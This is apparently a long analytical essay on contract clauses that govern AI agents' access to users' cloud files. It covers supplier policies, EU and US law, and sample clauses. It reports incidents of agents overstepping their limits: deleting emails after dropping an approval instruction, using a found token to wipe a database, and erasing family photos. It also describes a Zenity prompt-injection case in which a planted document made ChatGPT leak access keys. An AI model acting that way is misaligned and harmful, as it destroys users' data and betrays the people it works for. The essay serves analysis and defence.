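Human reviewers, including staff of Google's contractors, review some Gemini chats from personal accounts. They judge whether the answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. Google says the data it collects for Gemini includes information from connected apps, and it tells users not to enter confidential information they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before contractors receive them, but that alone wouldn't remove a name and address on a receipt.

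Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity. It deletes other saved activity after 18 months by default, and users can change this to 3 months, 36 months or no automatic deletion.

The Keep Activity setting controls whether Google uses future chats for training and for review aimed at improving its services. Google requires the setting to be on before Gemini can connect to Workspace, so a cautious user who turns it off also loses the Drive connection. This requirement is the clearest overreach in Google's terms for connected files, because Gemini has to read a receipt to answer a question about it, but the task doesn't require Google to train on the receipt. Even with the setting off, Google keeps new chats for 72 hours and may use human reviewers for safety.

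Google has separate rules for Search. On a help page from April 2026, Google says reviewers see some of the data that AI Mode, its conversational search feature, processes from connected apps. This includes summaries and excerpts of emails and files, which Google also uses for training. If the original is short or especially relevant, "the summary may just be the email or file", so an emailed receipt could be included in full. Google says it takes steps to reduce personal information before training or contractors' review, except when dealing with abuse or harm.

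The terms for experimental features can be looser still. Google's *Disclaimers & data usage* says that human reviewers may read and annotate interactions with Gemini in Drive's side panel under Workspace Labs, a testing programme. Under the notice for a similar programme, Workspace Experiments, reviewers may rate documents that Google's software selects. Google promises to aggregate or pseudonymise these documents first, unless the user includes them in feedback.

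O'Shei (2026), in *Google opens consumer Drive and email to human review*, calls the current position a reversal. When Google first connected Workspace to its chatbot in September 2023, it promised that human reviewers wouldn't see content from Gmail, Docs or Drive. O'Shei also claims that Gemini fetches files in response to casual questions that don't mention them, which would mean that users can't keep a file from reviewers by wording their questions carefully. The evidence is a single code repository, though, and Google's help page tells users to ask for Workspace content explicitly in each new conversation.

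Business customers get much better terms. In its privacy guide for Workspace organisations, Google (2026) promises not to let humans review their content, or train on it outside the customer's own domain, without permission. Personal Intelligence isn't available to these customers. Google can evidently run the same kind of feature without these uses, so it is hard to argue that the feature needs them.

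### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft promise

The other large suppliers also treat business accounts more strictly. The entries for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Microsoft's Copilot are based on their published policies in 2025.

| Supplier | Training, personal accounts | Human review, personal accounts | Retention, personal accounts | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Not directly on connected Google files, with exceptions | Allowed for abuse, support and legal matters, and for improving models unless the user opts out | Deletes chats within 30 days of the user's request, with exceptions | No training by default |
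| Anthropic (Claude) | Not on raw files from connected apps; on chats if the user allows it | By exception, such as feedback or enforcing its rules | Deletes chats within 30 days of the user's request; up to five years for chats used in training | No training by default |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | On Copilot chats unless the user opts out; not on file content in its home Office apps | Allowed by its privacy statement | 18 months by default for Copilot chats | No training of foundation models on prompts, responses or work files; the customer sets retention |

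A policy's exceptions can matter more than its main rule. OpenAI says it doesn't train its "generalized models" on data taken directly from connected Google apps or anything derived from it. It makes exceptions for conversations that users submit as feedback, material they paste or upload themselves, and data "included in ChatGPT's response".

If the user wants 240 receipts in one spreadsheet and ChatGPT lists the shops, dates and sums in its reply, the exception covers most of the data worth protecting, because that data is now part of the response. The user can avoid this by turning off "Improve the model for everyone". OpenAI then promises not to use the app data to improve its models, even if it appears in a conversation. Unlike Google with Gemini, OpenAI doesn't say this setting must be on to connect Drive.

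Anthropic's rule had a similar gap in 2025. It excluded raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, but Anthropic could train on material that users copied into a conversation if they had allowed training on their chats. When a supplier says it doesn't train on "your files", it's worth asking whether that covers quotations, summaries and finished work.

OpenAI keeps existing chats and saved memories after a user disconnects Google Drive, and the user has to delete each separately. OpenAI removes deleted chats within 30 days, unless it has already separated them from the user's identity or must keep them to meet security or legal obligations.

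### Legal limits in Europe

A 1993 EU directive on unfair terms covers standard contracts between businesses and consumers. A term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance against the consumer. Unfair terms don't bind the consumer. Terms must be in plain language, and courts read ambiguous ones in the consumer's favour. The directive also lists terms that may be unfair, such as one that lets the company change the contract without a valid reason specified in it.

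The French consumer group UFC-Que Choisir used such rules against three platforms. The Paris regional court ruled against Twitter in August 2018, against Google over its social network Google+ in February 2019, and against Facebook in April 2019. The court rejected Twitter's argument that consumer law didn't apply to a free service. It reasoned that users gave Twitter data in exchange for the service, and that the company could turn this data into money.

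The court struck down hundreds of clauses in the three cases, including the content licences. French copyright law requires a transfer of rights to name each right and define its extent, purpose, place and duration. A worldwide licence to do nearly everything with whatever a user might post didn't meet that standard.

These rulings showed that a court can void a content licence for vagueness, without proof that the company misused anyone's work. They didn't stop companies from using broad licences. Each company had to pay the consumer group €30,000 in damages, a trivial sum for firms of that size. Google's 2020 licence has separate entries for scope, rights, purpose and duration, which is close to the French list. The rulings may have influenced this, but a company can itemise a licence and still make it very broad.

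Unfair-terms law also leaves out many of the people who complained about WeTransfer. A designer who sends drawings to a client is acting in the course of business and so isn't a consumer under the directive.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, also protects that designer's personal data, but not the drawings as such. Under its purpose limitation principle, a company must collect personal data for specified, explicit purposes and not process it further in ways incompatible with them. If the company has neither new consent nor a specific law to rely on, it must judge compatibility by considering the link between the old and new purposes, the context, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences for people and any safeguards. Moving a stored receipt to a new server is plainly compatible, but using it to choose advertisements is much harder to defend.

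The GDPR has made it harder for companies to justify using personal data for advertising by writing it into a contract. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company can rely on contractual necessity only for processing that is objectively indispensable to the service. The court doubted that personalised content on a social network met that test.

AI training has been harder to stop, partly because companies can rely on "legitimate interests" instead of consent. In May 2025 a higher regional court in Cologne refused to block Meta from training AI on adults' public posts. A company would find it harder to defend training on private files in a drive, since their owners never chose to publish them. For Gemini, Google relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis for improving its services and training new models, and on contract for answering the user's requests.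 It tells European users that they may object to the processing, but they have to notice it and act themselves.

### The US warning about quiet changes

American law has no general equivalent of purpose limitation, so a company's own promises matter more. In February 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, warned AI companies that they may be acting unfairly or deceptively if they start sharing people's data or training AI on it, and tell them only through a surreptitious, retroactive change to their terms.

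The agency had acted on this principle before, in two cases about data that people had handed over under an earlier promise. In 2004 it settled with Gateway Learning, an educational company that had rented out customers' information after promising not to, then applied a looser policy to data it already held. In 2023 it brought a similar complaint against the genetic testing firm 1Health.io, which paid $75,000.

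The warning doesn't ban wider terms, and a company that openly announces them for future data faces much less risk from it. WeTransfer gave existing customers more than five weeks' notice of its 2025 clause, and pressure from its own users made it back down.

Google's October change is harder to judge. The FTC's reasoning fits best if a user connected Gmail under the old promise and Google then uses summaries of those emails for ads. Google could answer that it published the new policy alongside a comparison with the old one, and that users can disconnect at any time. As of 1 November, anoni.net had found no public response to the change from any data protection authority.

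## Deciding what carries over from storing files to acting on them

The parts of a storage licence worth copying into an access clause are mostly those that limit what the company can do. The list of permitted acts is a poor model because the same verbs allow far more when applied to an agent. A storage provider needs permission to "modify" files so it can make thumbnails, but the same permission could let an agent rewrite a tenancy agreement.

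### What to keep

The licence term that carries over best is one that limits use to a stated purpose. Dropbox's rewritten licence of 2011 gave the company only the rights it needed to run its service. An agent supplier can accept a similar limit, giving the agent only the file access it needs for the user's task.

The rule that users keep ownership of their files carries over too. A storage licence applies it to the files users upload, but an agent's access clause must also cover the new files the agent makes. Copyright may not protect a spreadsheet that software compiled from 240 receipts, so the clause should state that the supplier claims no rights in the results either.

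An agent supplier could copy Google's rule about signed agreements with contractors with almost no changes. The supplier might pass the text of a receipt to a hosting firm, a text-recognition service and the company that runs the language model. The user probably has no contract with any of them.

An end date is easier to set for an agent's access than for storage. People usually want storage to continue indefinitely, but the receipts job is over once the spreadsheet exists.

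| Element | In a storage licence | For an agent | Carries over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed purpose | Running the storage service | Finishing the task the user set | Yes, in narrower form |
| Retained ownership | Covers uploaded files | Also covers what the agent makes from them | Yes, in wider form |
| Contractors under contract | Server and support companies | Also model suppliers and connected tools | Yes |
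| End date | Deletion of the file or closure of the account | End of the task | Yes, and much sooner |
| "Process", "use", "modify" | Routine operations such as backup and previews | Could include editing, sending, deleting and combining | **No** |
| "Other features" | New ways to store or view files | New kinds of action | **No** |

### Why "process" is too broad

Permission to "process" files can be broader than it sounds, because the GDPR defines processing as any operation on personal data, including storage, alteration, disclosure, combination and erasure. A supplier with general permission to process the receipts could argue that it may correct them, email them, merge them with the user's calendar and delete the originals. A court might well read the word more narrowly in a consumer contract, but the user would be arguing for that reading after the files were gone.

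The word does less harm in a storage licence because engineers decide beforehand what the software does with a file. An agent chooses what to do as it works, using whatever tools it has. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, therefore argues for checking permission each time an agent tries to use a tool, instead of relying on one broad grant at the start. These checks cover reading as well as writing and sending.

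Combining files is the easiest of these acts to overlook. One pharmacy receipt reveals little, but 240 receipts in date order could show an illness, a weekly routine and the fortnight when the house was empty. An agent could work this out using only files the user had approved. Surapani and colleagues count limits on aggregation among the main unresolved gaps in controlling agents.

### The purpose changes with each task

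A storage provider's purpose can stay the same for years, while an agent might make a spreadsheet on Monday and prepare a tax return on Tuesday. Users often state an agent's purpose only in a chat message, and no standing licence can list all those purposes in advance. An access clause can instead tie each permission to the current task and any conditions the user attached.

An agent can also lose track of those conditions. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) describes how, in February 2026, an agent deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software for building personal assistants. By Yue's account, she had told it to suggest deletions and wait for approval, which had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software condensed the conversation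 to save space and dropped the instruction. Yue couldn't stop the agent remotely and had to intervene at the computer.

A condition such as "ask me before deleting" therefore belongs in the written clause, backed by a technical control, because a chat message is an unreliable place to keep it.

### A file can change what the agent does

The wording of a stored document doesn't change what the storage service does next, but it can change what an agent does next. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that agents usually run. The language model requests a tool, such as one that opens a file, and the software adds the result to the list of messages that the model reads before choosing its next step.

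Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used agents of this kind, including one built with security as a main goal and another that runs inside a protective wrapper. All four put trusted and untrusted material into the same list. The researchers left out coding assistants and focused on agents that run on the user's own machine and accept add-ons, so the results may not hold for more tightly controlled products.

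Researchers at the security firm Zenity showed in August 2025 how prompt injection can work through cloud storage. They hid instructions in a document and shared it with a Google Drive account connected to ChatGPT. When the user asked only for a summary, ChatGPT searched the drive for secret access keys and leaked them to the researchers. OpenAI blocked that particular method.

A storage licence can treat reading as the least risky permission, but letting an agent read files is low-risk only if the agent has no way to send out what it finds. Anyone judging an access clause should therefore consider reading and sending together, even if each looks reasonable alone.

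### Mistakes can reach people outside the agreement

In April 2026, a coding agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a live database and its backups (Ticong, 2026, *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*). According to the company's founder, the deletion affected rental businesses that used the software for reservations, payments and customer profiles. None of those businesses had given the agent any permissions.

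Many people keep passwords and keys in ordinary documents, so an agent with permission to read a folder may find credentials for other systems. An access clause should say that the agent may not use credentials it finds in files. A storage licence has little reason to mention this, since storing a file doesn't involve using the passwords in it.

Files also contain information about other people. A shared restaurant bill may name a friend, and a folder of expense claims may name clients. The user can agree to the agent reading these files but can't waive the friend's or the clients' rights.

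### Some acts can't be undone

In February 2026, a venture capitalist asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent to organise his wife's desktop and gave it permission to delete temporary Office files. By his account, summarised in the AI Incident Database (2026), it deleted a folder holding about 15 years of family photos. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* adds that the agent used terminal commands, which bypassed the Trash folder, and that standard recovery tools failed. Apple support eventually helped him restore the photos through iCloud.

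He had authorised the deletion of temporary files only. "Delete" could also mean either moving a file to a folder from which anyone can retrieve it or erasing it. Google Drive keeps files in its trash for 30 days, so if an agent can delete files only by moving them there, people have time to notice a mistake. An access clause should permit the recoverable act ("move to trash") and leave out erasure.

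A user can reverse an edit if the storage service keeps the earlier version, but can't recall an email once someone has read it. Agents also leave less time to catch errors. As eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* points out, a bad chatbot answer usually has no effect until a person acts on it, while an agent with permission to delete can carry out its own mistake.

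### Helper agents and tools

A user may think they are giving access to one agent when several will get it. In July 2026, an investor using OpenAI's Codex coding agent in a high-autonomy mode lost most of the files in his Mac's home directory during a cleanup task. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* (2026), a helper agent with a reviewing role reportedly got a file path wrong and ran the deletion.

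OpenAI investigated a handful of similar reports about GPT-5.6. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on Codex, blamed an "honest mistake" by the model. The deletions happened most often when users had enabled full access without a sandbox, which confines a program to certain files. But according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI said such deletions shouldn't happen even in unprotected mode.

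Surapani and colleagues warn that helper agents may have their own credentials, memories and hidden instructions. In a well-designed system, permissions can only shrink as one agent passes work to another. For example, a helper that reads blurry scans should be able to open those scans but not delete them.

If an outside company supplies a helper or tool, the agent supplier can use a contract to hold that company to its promises. That won't work for the anonymous author of a free add-on. According to Pirch and colleagues, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious add-ons for OpenClaw in February 2026. The access clause shouldn't give an add-on access to the files unless someone has agreed to take responsibility for it.

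### The reply that storage services act too

Someone could object that storage providers have never been passive. They scan files, remove content that breaks their rules and close inactive accounts, all of which their loosely worded terms permit. The effects can be serious and hard to reverse. In 2022 The New York Times reported that Google's systems had flagged photos a father took of his young son's infection for a doctor as child abuse. Google closed his account and reported him. The police cleared him, but Google didn't restore the account.

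This objection is largely right. It rules out a neat contrast between passive storage and active agents, and it gives users a reason to want tighter limits on deletion in storage licences too.

Providers and agents still differ in how they come to act on a file and in whose name they act. A provider generally applies its rules to all its customers, and when it removes a file, nobody thinks the user did. It shares a file because the user pressed a button to share it. An agent decides which file to share, and with whom, by interpreting a request, and the recipient may then see an ordinary message from the user.

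Sorting permissions by action therefore makes more sense than sorting them by type of company. When a storage provider adds an agent to its own service, as Google has with Gemini in Drive, its old permission to "modify" files for previews shouldn't cover the agent's edits.

### Who answers for the agent's acts

A content licence protects a provider such as Google from a copyright claim. It doesn't make the provider the user's representative, and backing up a photo doesn't commit the user to anything.

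An agent can commit the user to an agreement. For example, an agent sorting receipts might find a builder's quotation and accept the price by replying from the user's email account. The builder may then buy the materials.

If a human assistant had sent that reply, an American court would ask whether the assistant had authority. Actual authority depends on what the assistant could reasonably believe the employer wanted, judging by the employer's words and conduct. An instruction to sort receipts wouldn't normally authorise the assistant to hire a builder. But the employer could still owe the money under apparent authority, which depends on whether the builder could reasonably believe the assistant was authorised. That belief must come from something the employer did, such as letting the assistant use the same account to accept earlier quotations.

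Agency law fits software awkwardly. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as legal agents. In *Agentic AI Part II*, the US law firm Frankfurt Kurnit agrees that AI agents probably won't count as legal persons, since they can't pay damages or appear in court, but it expects agency law to be one of the main frameworks that courts apply to them. *AI agent agency*, a position paper, is more sceptical and stresses the limitations of agency law for AI.

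The choice could decide the builder's case. If the court compares the agent to an assistant, the user can argue that it went beyond its instructions. If it treats the agent as only a tool, the acceptance looks much more like an email the user sent by mistake. Either way, the builder saw a normal message from the right address. Mondaq's *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction* explains that online shops treat a logged-in customer's click as authorised because the person, the account and the action are closely linked. Agents weaken that link, often in ways that outsiders can't see.

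Federal law has covered "electronic agents" since the E-SIGN Act of 2000. The term means automated software that initiates an action or responds to electronic records without a person reviewing it at the time, which describes many AI agents. Under the act, a contract isn't invalid merely because an electronic agent helped form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. The act doesn't define when an agent's action is attributable to that person.

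The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, goes a little further. Under the statute, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing. An electronic record is attributed to a person if it was that person's act, which any relevant evidence can be used to show. The statute also lets individuals undo certain mistakes they make when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as mistyping an order on a website that offers no chance to correct it. This doesn't obviously help a user whose own agent makes the mistake.

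Blaming the software is unlikely to work as a defence. Baker McKenzie's *Legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) finds that the people and organisations behind an agent are generally accountable for it. A California law in force since 1 January 2026 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. An ordinary customer could count as having "used" the system. Defendants can still dispute causation on other grounds.

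An access clause can settle whether the user or the agent supplier bears the loss, but it has little effect on the builder, who has never seen it. PYMNTS (2026) quotes a law firm making a similar point about contracts between businesses and their AI vendors, which "do not bind consumers or regulators". Accepting offers and sending messages therefore need separate permissions, and an agent that sorts receipts should have neither.

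### When the user agrees and the platform objects

*Amazon v. Perplexity* is the leading American case on whether a user can let an agent into an online account against the platform's wishes. It concerns shopping, but the same dispute could arise over a cloud drive.

Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an optional AI assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products had no permission to use Amazon's store. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, reports that Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block it. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the main federal law against hacking) and a similar California law.

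Amazon won at first, when a district judge ordered Perplexity on 9 March 2026 to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had obtained. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the judge relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, an earlier appeal decision against a company that had used Facebook on its customers' behalf. On this view, its users' permission didn't help Perplexity once Amazon had told it to stop.

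The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the order on 4 August. Its reasoning, described in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), depends heavily on how Comet works. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the page. Only the browser on the user's computer contacts Amazon. The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the help of a tool and that Perplexity doesn't access it. It also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

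The court found that Perplexity hadn't accessed Amazon's computers, so it did not go on to decide whether the user's permission overrides the platform's objection. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court as warning, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The court left other claims against Perplexity open and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

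Amazon has since turned to those terms. The appeals court rejected its latest attempt to bar Perplexity on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. The August ruling decided only whether to block Perplexity while the case proceeds, and the case is now back in the district court. If evidence undermines the court's description of how Comet works, Perplexity could lose its best argument.

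Amazon also blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, from its store that month. It told users in a pop-up that an unauthorised agent's access violated conditions they had agreed to. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can't see people's passwords.

For cloud storage, the legal position depends largely on how the agent connects. An agent that works in a browser on the user's own computer resembles Comet. If the browser runs on the supplier's servers, those servers contact the storage provider directly, and Ropes & Gray warn that a court might then decide differently. An agent with an access token issued by the provider also connects from the supplier's servers, but the provider would struggle to call that access unauthorised while the token is valid and the agent stays within the permissions it grants.

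Contract claims remain a risk even where hacking claims fail. Ropes & Gray cite LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ, which collected data from LinkedIn's public pages. hiQ won an important appeal under the hacking law, but had to accept a $500,000 judgment after a court found it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks in comments on McCarthy's article what Perplexity's victory means for its users, since they are now the ones accessing Amazon.

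Only the storage provider can give an agent supplier permission, so an access clause can't grant it. The clause should require the agent to use the official connection and to stop if the provider withdraws its consent. A shopper blocked by Amazon can buy a kettle elsewhere, but someone whose storage account is suspended may be unable to open any of their 12,000 files.

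## Writing the access clause

A drafter can take the limits of an access clause from a storage licence, but needs another model for the acts the clause permits. The closest model is the contract that the GDPR requires when one company handles personal data for another.

### The GDPR's contract for processors

Under the GDPR, the controller is whoever decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor is whoever processes it on the controller's behalf. In an example adapted from *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), a shoe shop that hires a research firm to analyse a survey of its customers is the controller, and the firm is the processor.

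Article 28 of the GDPR, which EUR-Lex publishes in full, requires a binding written contract between the controller and the processor. The contract must state the subject matter, duration, nature and purpose of the processing, the type of data and the categories of people it concerns. The processor may act "only on documented instructions from the controller", unless EU or national law requires otherwise. It needs the controller's written authorisation to bring in another processor, and when the service ends it must delete or return the data, whichever the controller chooses. If a processor decides the purposes of processing itself, it breaks the regulation, and the law treats it as a controller for that processing.

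This suits agents because a processor has no permission to act until it receives an instruction, whereas a storage provider may do anything its licence lists whenever the purpose requires it. A supplier on these terms could read the receipts once the user had asked for a spreadsheet, but would need another instruction before using them for a tax return.

The EDPB, the joint board of the EU's data protection authorities, wants these contracts to be specific. Its *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021) say a contract shouldn't merely repeat the regulation or describe the data as "personal data". One of its examples of a good description is "video images of individuals as they enter and leave the facility". For the receipts, an equivalent would be "shop names, dates, items, sums and partial card numbers". Instructions can take any documented form,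 including email, and the board recommends keeping them with the contract. A chat message could qualify if the supplier stores it alongside the clause.

Processors keep some freedom over practical methods, so an agent could decide how to read a blurry scan. Searching the user's email for a clearer copy would go too far, because the user never mentioned the email account.

### Where the model fits consumer agents badly

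Someone sorting their own receipts at home may fall outside the GDPR, which exempts purely personal or household activity. The privacy group noyb (2020) argued, while the European Data Protection Board's guidelines were still a draft, that this exemption frees private users from a controller's duties but still lets them instruct a processor, which remains bound by the law. That reading makes sense, but much of the official guidance is written for organisations. For example, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), from Spain's data protection authority, does not cover domestic use. A consumer's clause should therefore state the user's rights over the processor instead of assuming that Article 28 supplies them.

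A supplier can also have two roles at once. It acts as a processor when it compiles the spreadsheet, but it is a controller if it trains its own models on the receipts. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), a provider that deploys an agent for a business client must document which role it has. Writing "we are only a processor" into the clause wouldn't settle the supplier's role, because the EDPB looks at what a company actually does.

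Article 28 also assumes that the controller has enough power to give orders, but in practice the supplier usually writes the contract. noyb found standard contracts that prohibited certain instructions or undermined the right to an audit, and processors that refused to sign a contract at all. Few consumers could audit a data centre anyway, and a readable record of what the agent did would help them more.

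Under the board's rules, a processor that wants to change its standard data terms must notify the controller directly and get its approval. Publishing the new version on a website isn't enough. This rule would help consumers a great deal. The AEPD observes that online services often change their contracts unilaterally.

Users' instructions are another weak point. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that it is difficult to specify in advance which personal data an agent will process, or why. Documenting an instruction preserves the user's words but not how the agent interpreted them. As a possible remedy, Sharma and colleagues mention having the agent restate the task and the user confirm it before work starts. The supplier could then file the confirmed version as the instruction.

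Article 28 covers only personal data, but a drive may also hold technical drawings and unfinished novels. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that data protection law determines who is liable for an agent's processing but not whether an action was "authorised, proportionate or reversible", so the access clause has to deal with that question.

### Who makes the promise

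An agent probably can't make a binding promise of its own. If a clause reads only "the agent will not delete your files", it's unclear who has broken the promise when the agent deletes one. The clause should make a named company responsible for the agent.

Naming one company in the clause is safer for the user than covering the supplier's whole corporate group, because each subsidiary may have its own products and uses for the files. A supplier may want the wider wording to avoid redrafting when a service moves between subsidiaries. If the clause names one company, a subsidiary that has work to do on the files can be added to the list of other recipients.

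### Files and acts

The clause can cover the whole drive, a folder, a list of files or a description such as "all my receipts". A description can require broad access, because the agent might have to open all 12,000 files to find the ones that fit. Letting it search only file names would reveal less, though it would miss a receipt called "scan0047". A list is exact but tedious to make for 240 files. A folder is easy to picture and check, and for this job it's the best starting point, even if a few receipts are somewhere else.

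The clause also has to state whether it covers files added later. Covering them suits a monthly job, but it lets anyone else who can add files to the folder plant instructions for the agent.

The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, reports in *Data protection and privacy risks* that the people it consulted differed on how much an agent should see. Some wanted users to choose the files at the outset, perhaps widening access once the agent had proved reliable. Others preferred broad access from the start because context helps an agent perform better and personalise its results. The ICO itself says organisations shouldn't give an agent information "just because it might be useful in the future". An agent copying totals from receipts needs very little context in any case.

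A clause can limit the agent's acts by listing what it may do or what it may not. Bans reassure people because they name the things people fear, but they go out of date when the agent gains a new tool. A list of permitted acts excludes the new tool automatically. A clause can use both lists, provided it says that the bans are only examples. Otherwise the supplier could argue that anything not banned is allowed.

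### The task and its results

An access clause can describe a role, such as "help with my finances", or an outcome, such as one spreadsheet. A role spares the user from agreeing to each new job, but an outcome makes it possible to tell when the agent has finished and whether a particular act was part of the work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) recommends tying permissions to the current task and requiring explicit authorisation for anything outside it. A user who wants a spreadsheet every month can agree to a monthly task without giving the agent a general role.

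Saving the spreadsheet in a separate private folder avoids two problems. If it is in the receipts folder and the user shares that folder with a flatmate, the flatmate gets the totals too. Putting the data in a chat reply is convenient but may bring it under looser terms. If an accountant needs the spreadsheet, the user can check it and then send it.

### Copies, recipients and the end date

If the supplier keeps nothing, no later leak can expose the receipts, but nobody can investigate a wrong total without giving the agent access again. Keeping everything until the user deletes it makes follow-up questions easier, but many users will forget to delete it. The AEPD recommends separate deletion deadlines for different categories of data. The supplier could delete the receipts' contents soon after the job and keep a minimal record of the agent's actions for longer.

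The clause can name the other companies that may receive the files, describe them by category or leave the choice to the supplier. Names are the clearest, but they go out of date when the supplier changes its hosting firm. Article 28 allows a compromise in which the controller gives general authorisation and the processor gives notice of each change so that the controller can object. According to the EDPB, the processor has to point out each new company, and updating an online list from time to time isn't enough. The processor stays fully liable to the controller if a subcontractor fails in its data protection duties.

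The clause can end an agent's access when the job is finished or on a fixed date, whichever comes first. Ending access when the job is finished fits the purpose better, but a stalled job may never finish, and the fixed date covers that case. A fixed date alone could leave the agent with access for days after it has done the work.

### What needs fresh approval

The AEPD suggests human approval for irreversible acts, such as permanent deletion, sending messages and making payments, and for unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's area of work. It also suggests letting users set their own limits.

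Letting the agent do what the clause lists and ask about anything else makes more sense than requiring approval for everything. Few people would read 240 requests properly, and Sharma and colleagues warn that users who face a stream of low-level confirmations turn on automatic approval. Each approval should cover one act on one file, so that approving access to a receipt in the Downloads folder doesn't give the agent access to the whole folder.

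### A draft that overreaches

This draft borrows from storage licences, including phrases from Dropbox's *Terms of Service* (2025):

> You give us, our affiliates and trusted third parties permission to access, store, scan, process and modify your files as needed to organise your receipts, for related purposes, to provide these and other features, and to improve our services.

A supplier could offer this clause in good faith. It mentions receipts and never needs updating. But "your files" includes the 11,760 files that the job doesn't need, and "process" and "modify" could cover deleting the originals. The clause doesn't name the recipients or set an end date for either the access or the supplier's right to keep copies. If the supplier launches a budgeting feature next month, it can run the feature on the same files without asking.

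### A draft under which the task fails

Cutting everything back can produce a clause like this:

> The agent may read the PDF files in the folder "Receipts 2026" and copy the shop, date and total from each into one new spreadsheet. It may not open any other file, keep any data or use any outside service. Access ends after ten minutes.

Suppose 40 of the 240 receipts are phone photos. The agent has to skip them because they aren't PDFs. A 241st receipt, for a hotel, is in the Downloads folder, where the agent may not look, and the user has no way to give it permission. Some PDFs are scans, and if the supplier uses another company's text-recognition service to read them, the clause forbids that too. Taken literally, the ban on keeping data would stop the agent from remembering one receipt while it opened the next.

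The user might get a spreadsheet with 200 rows or fewer and not notice that anything is missing, because the clause doesn't require the agent to report what it skipped. A user who does notice may give up and grant access to the entire drive. The agent might also try to work around the failure, as many of the models Yang and colleagues tested did when narrow tools stopped working.

### A draft that works

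The third draft is longer, mostly because it says what happens when something goes wrong:

> 1. Example Ltd ("we") may let its agent list, open and read the files in your folder "Receipts 2026" as it stands when you start this task, and any other file you add to the task by name. The agent will use only your storage provider's official connection, and will stop if the provider withdraws its consent.
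> 2. The agent may do this only to produce one new spreadsheet listing each receipt's shop, date, currency and total. It will save the spreadsheet in your private folder "Spreadsheets" and tell you which files it could not read. The spreadsheet belongs to you.
> 3. Unless you approve it under paragraph 6, the agent may do nothing else with your files or accounts. For example, it may not change, move, share, send or delete a file, follow instructions it finds in a file, or use a password it finds there.
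> 4. We may pass the receipts only to the companies listed below, only for this task and under contracts with the same limits. We are responsible for what the agent and those companies do. We will tell you before we add or replace a company, and you may refuse.
> 5. Access ends when you accept the spreadsheet, when you cancel or after seven days, whichever comes first. Within 30 days after that, we and those companies will delete all our copies, extracts and summaries of the receipts. We will keep a record of the agent's actions, without the receipts' contents, for 90 days.
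> 6. Anything beyond these limits needs your approval at the time, and each approval covers only that file and that act. We will not use your files, or anything made from them, for training, advertising or human review unless you separately agree to that use.

| Phrase | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| "Example Ltd" | Use by the rest of the corporate group, unless the list of companies includes it |
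| "list, open and read" | Editing, moving, sharing and deleting |
| "your folder 'Receipts 2026'" | The other 11,760 files |
| "as it stands when you start" | Files that other people add later, including planted ones |
| "any other file you add to the task by name" | A search of the drive by the agent for more receipts |
| "only your storage provider's official connection" | Use of the password, or of a browser where the user has logged in |
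| "will stop if the provider withdraws its consent" | Carrying on after the provider objects |
| "only to produce one new spreadsheet" | A tax return, a profile of the user's spending, a dozen spreadsheets |
| "shop, date, currency and total" | Copying out the items bought, such as medicines, or card numbers |
| "your private folder" | Saving the results where other people can open them |
| "tell you which files it could not read" | Leaving receipts out without saying so |
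| "belongs to you" | A claim by the supplier to the spreadsheet |
| "nothing else", "for example" | Acts that nobody thought to ban, including those a new tool makes possible |
| "follow instructions it finds", "use a password" | Obeying a prompt injection; getting into other accounts |
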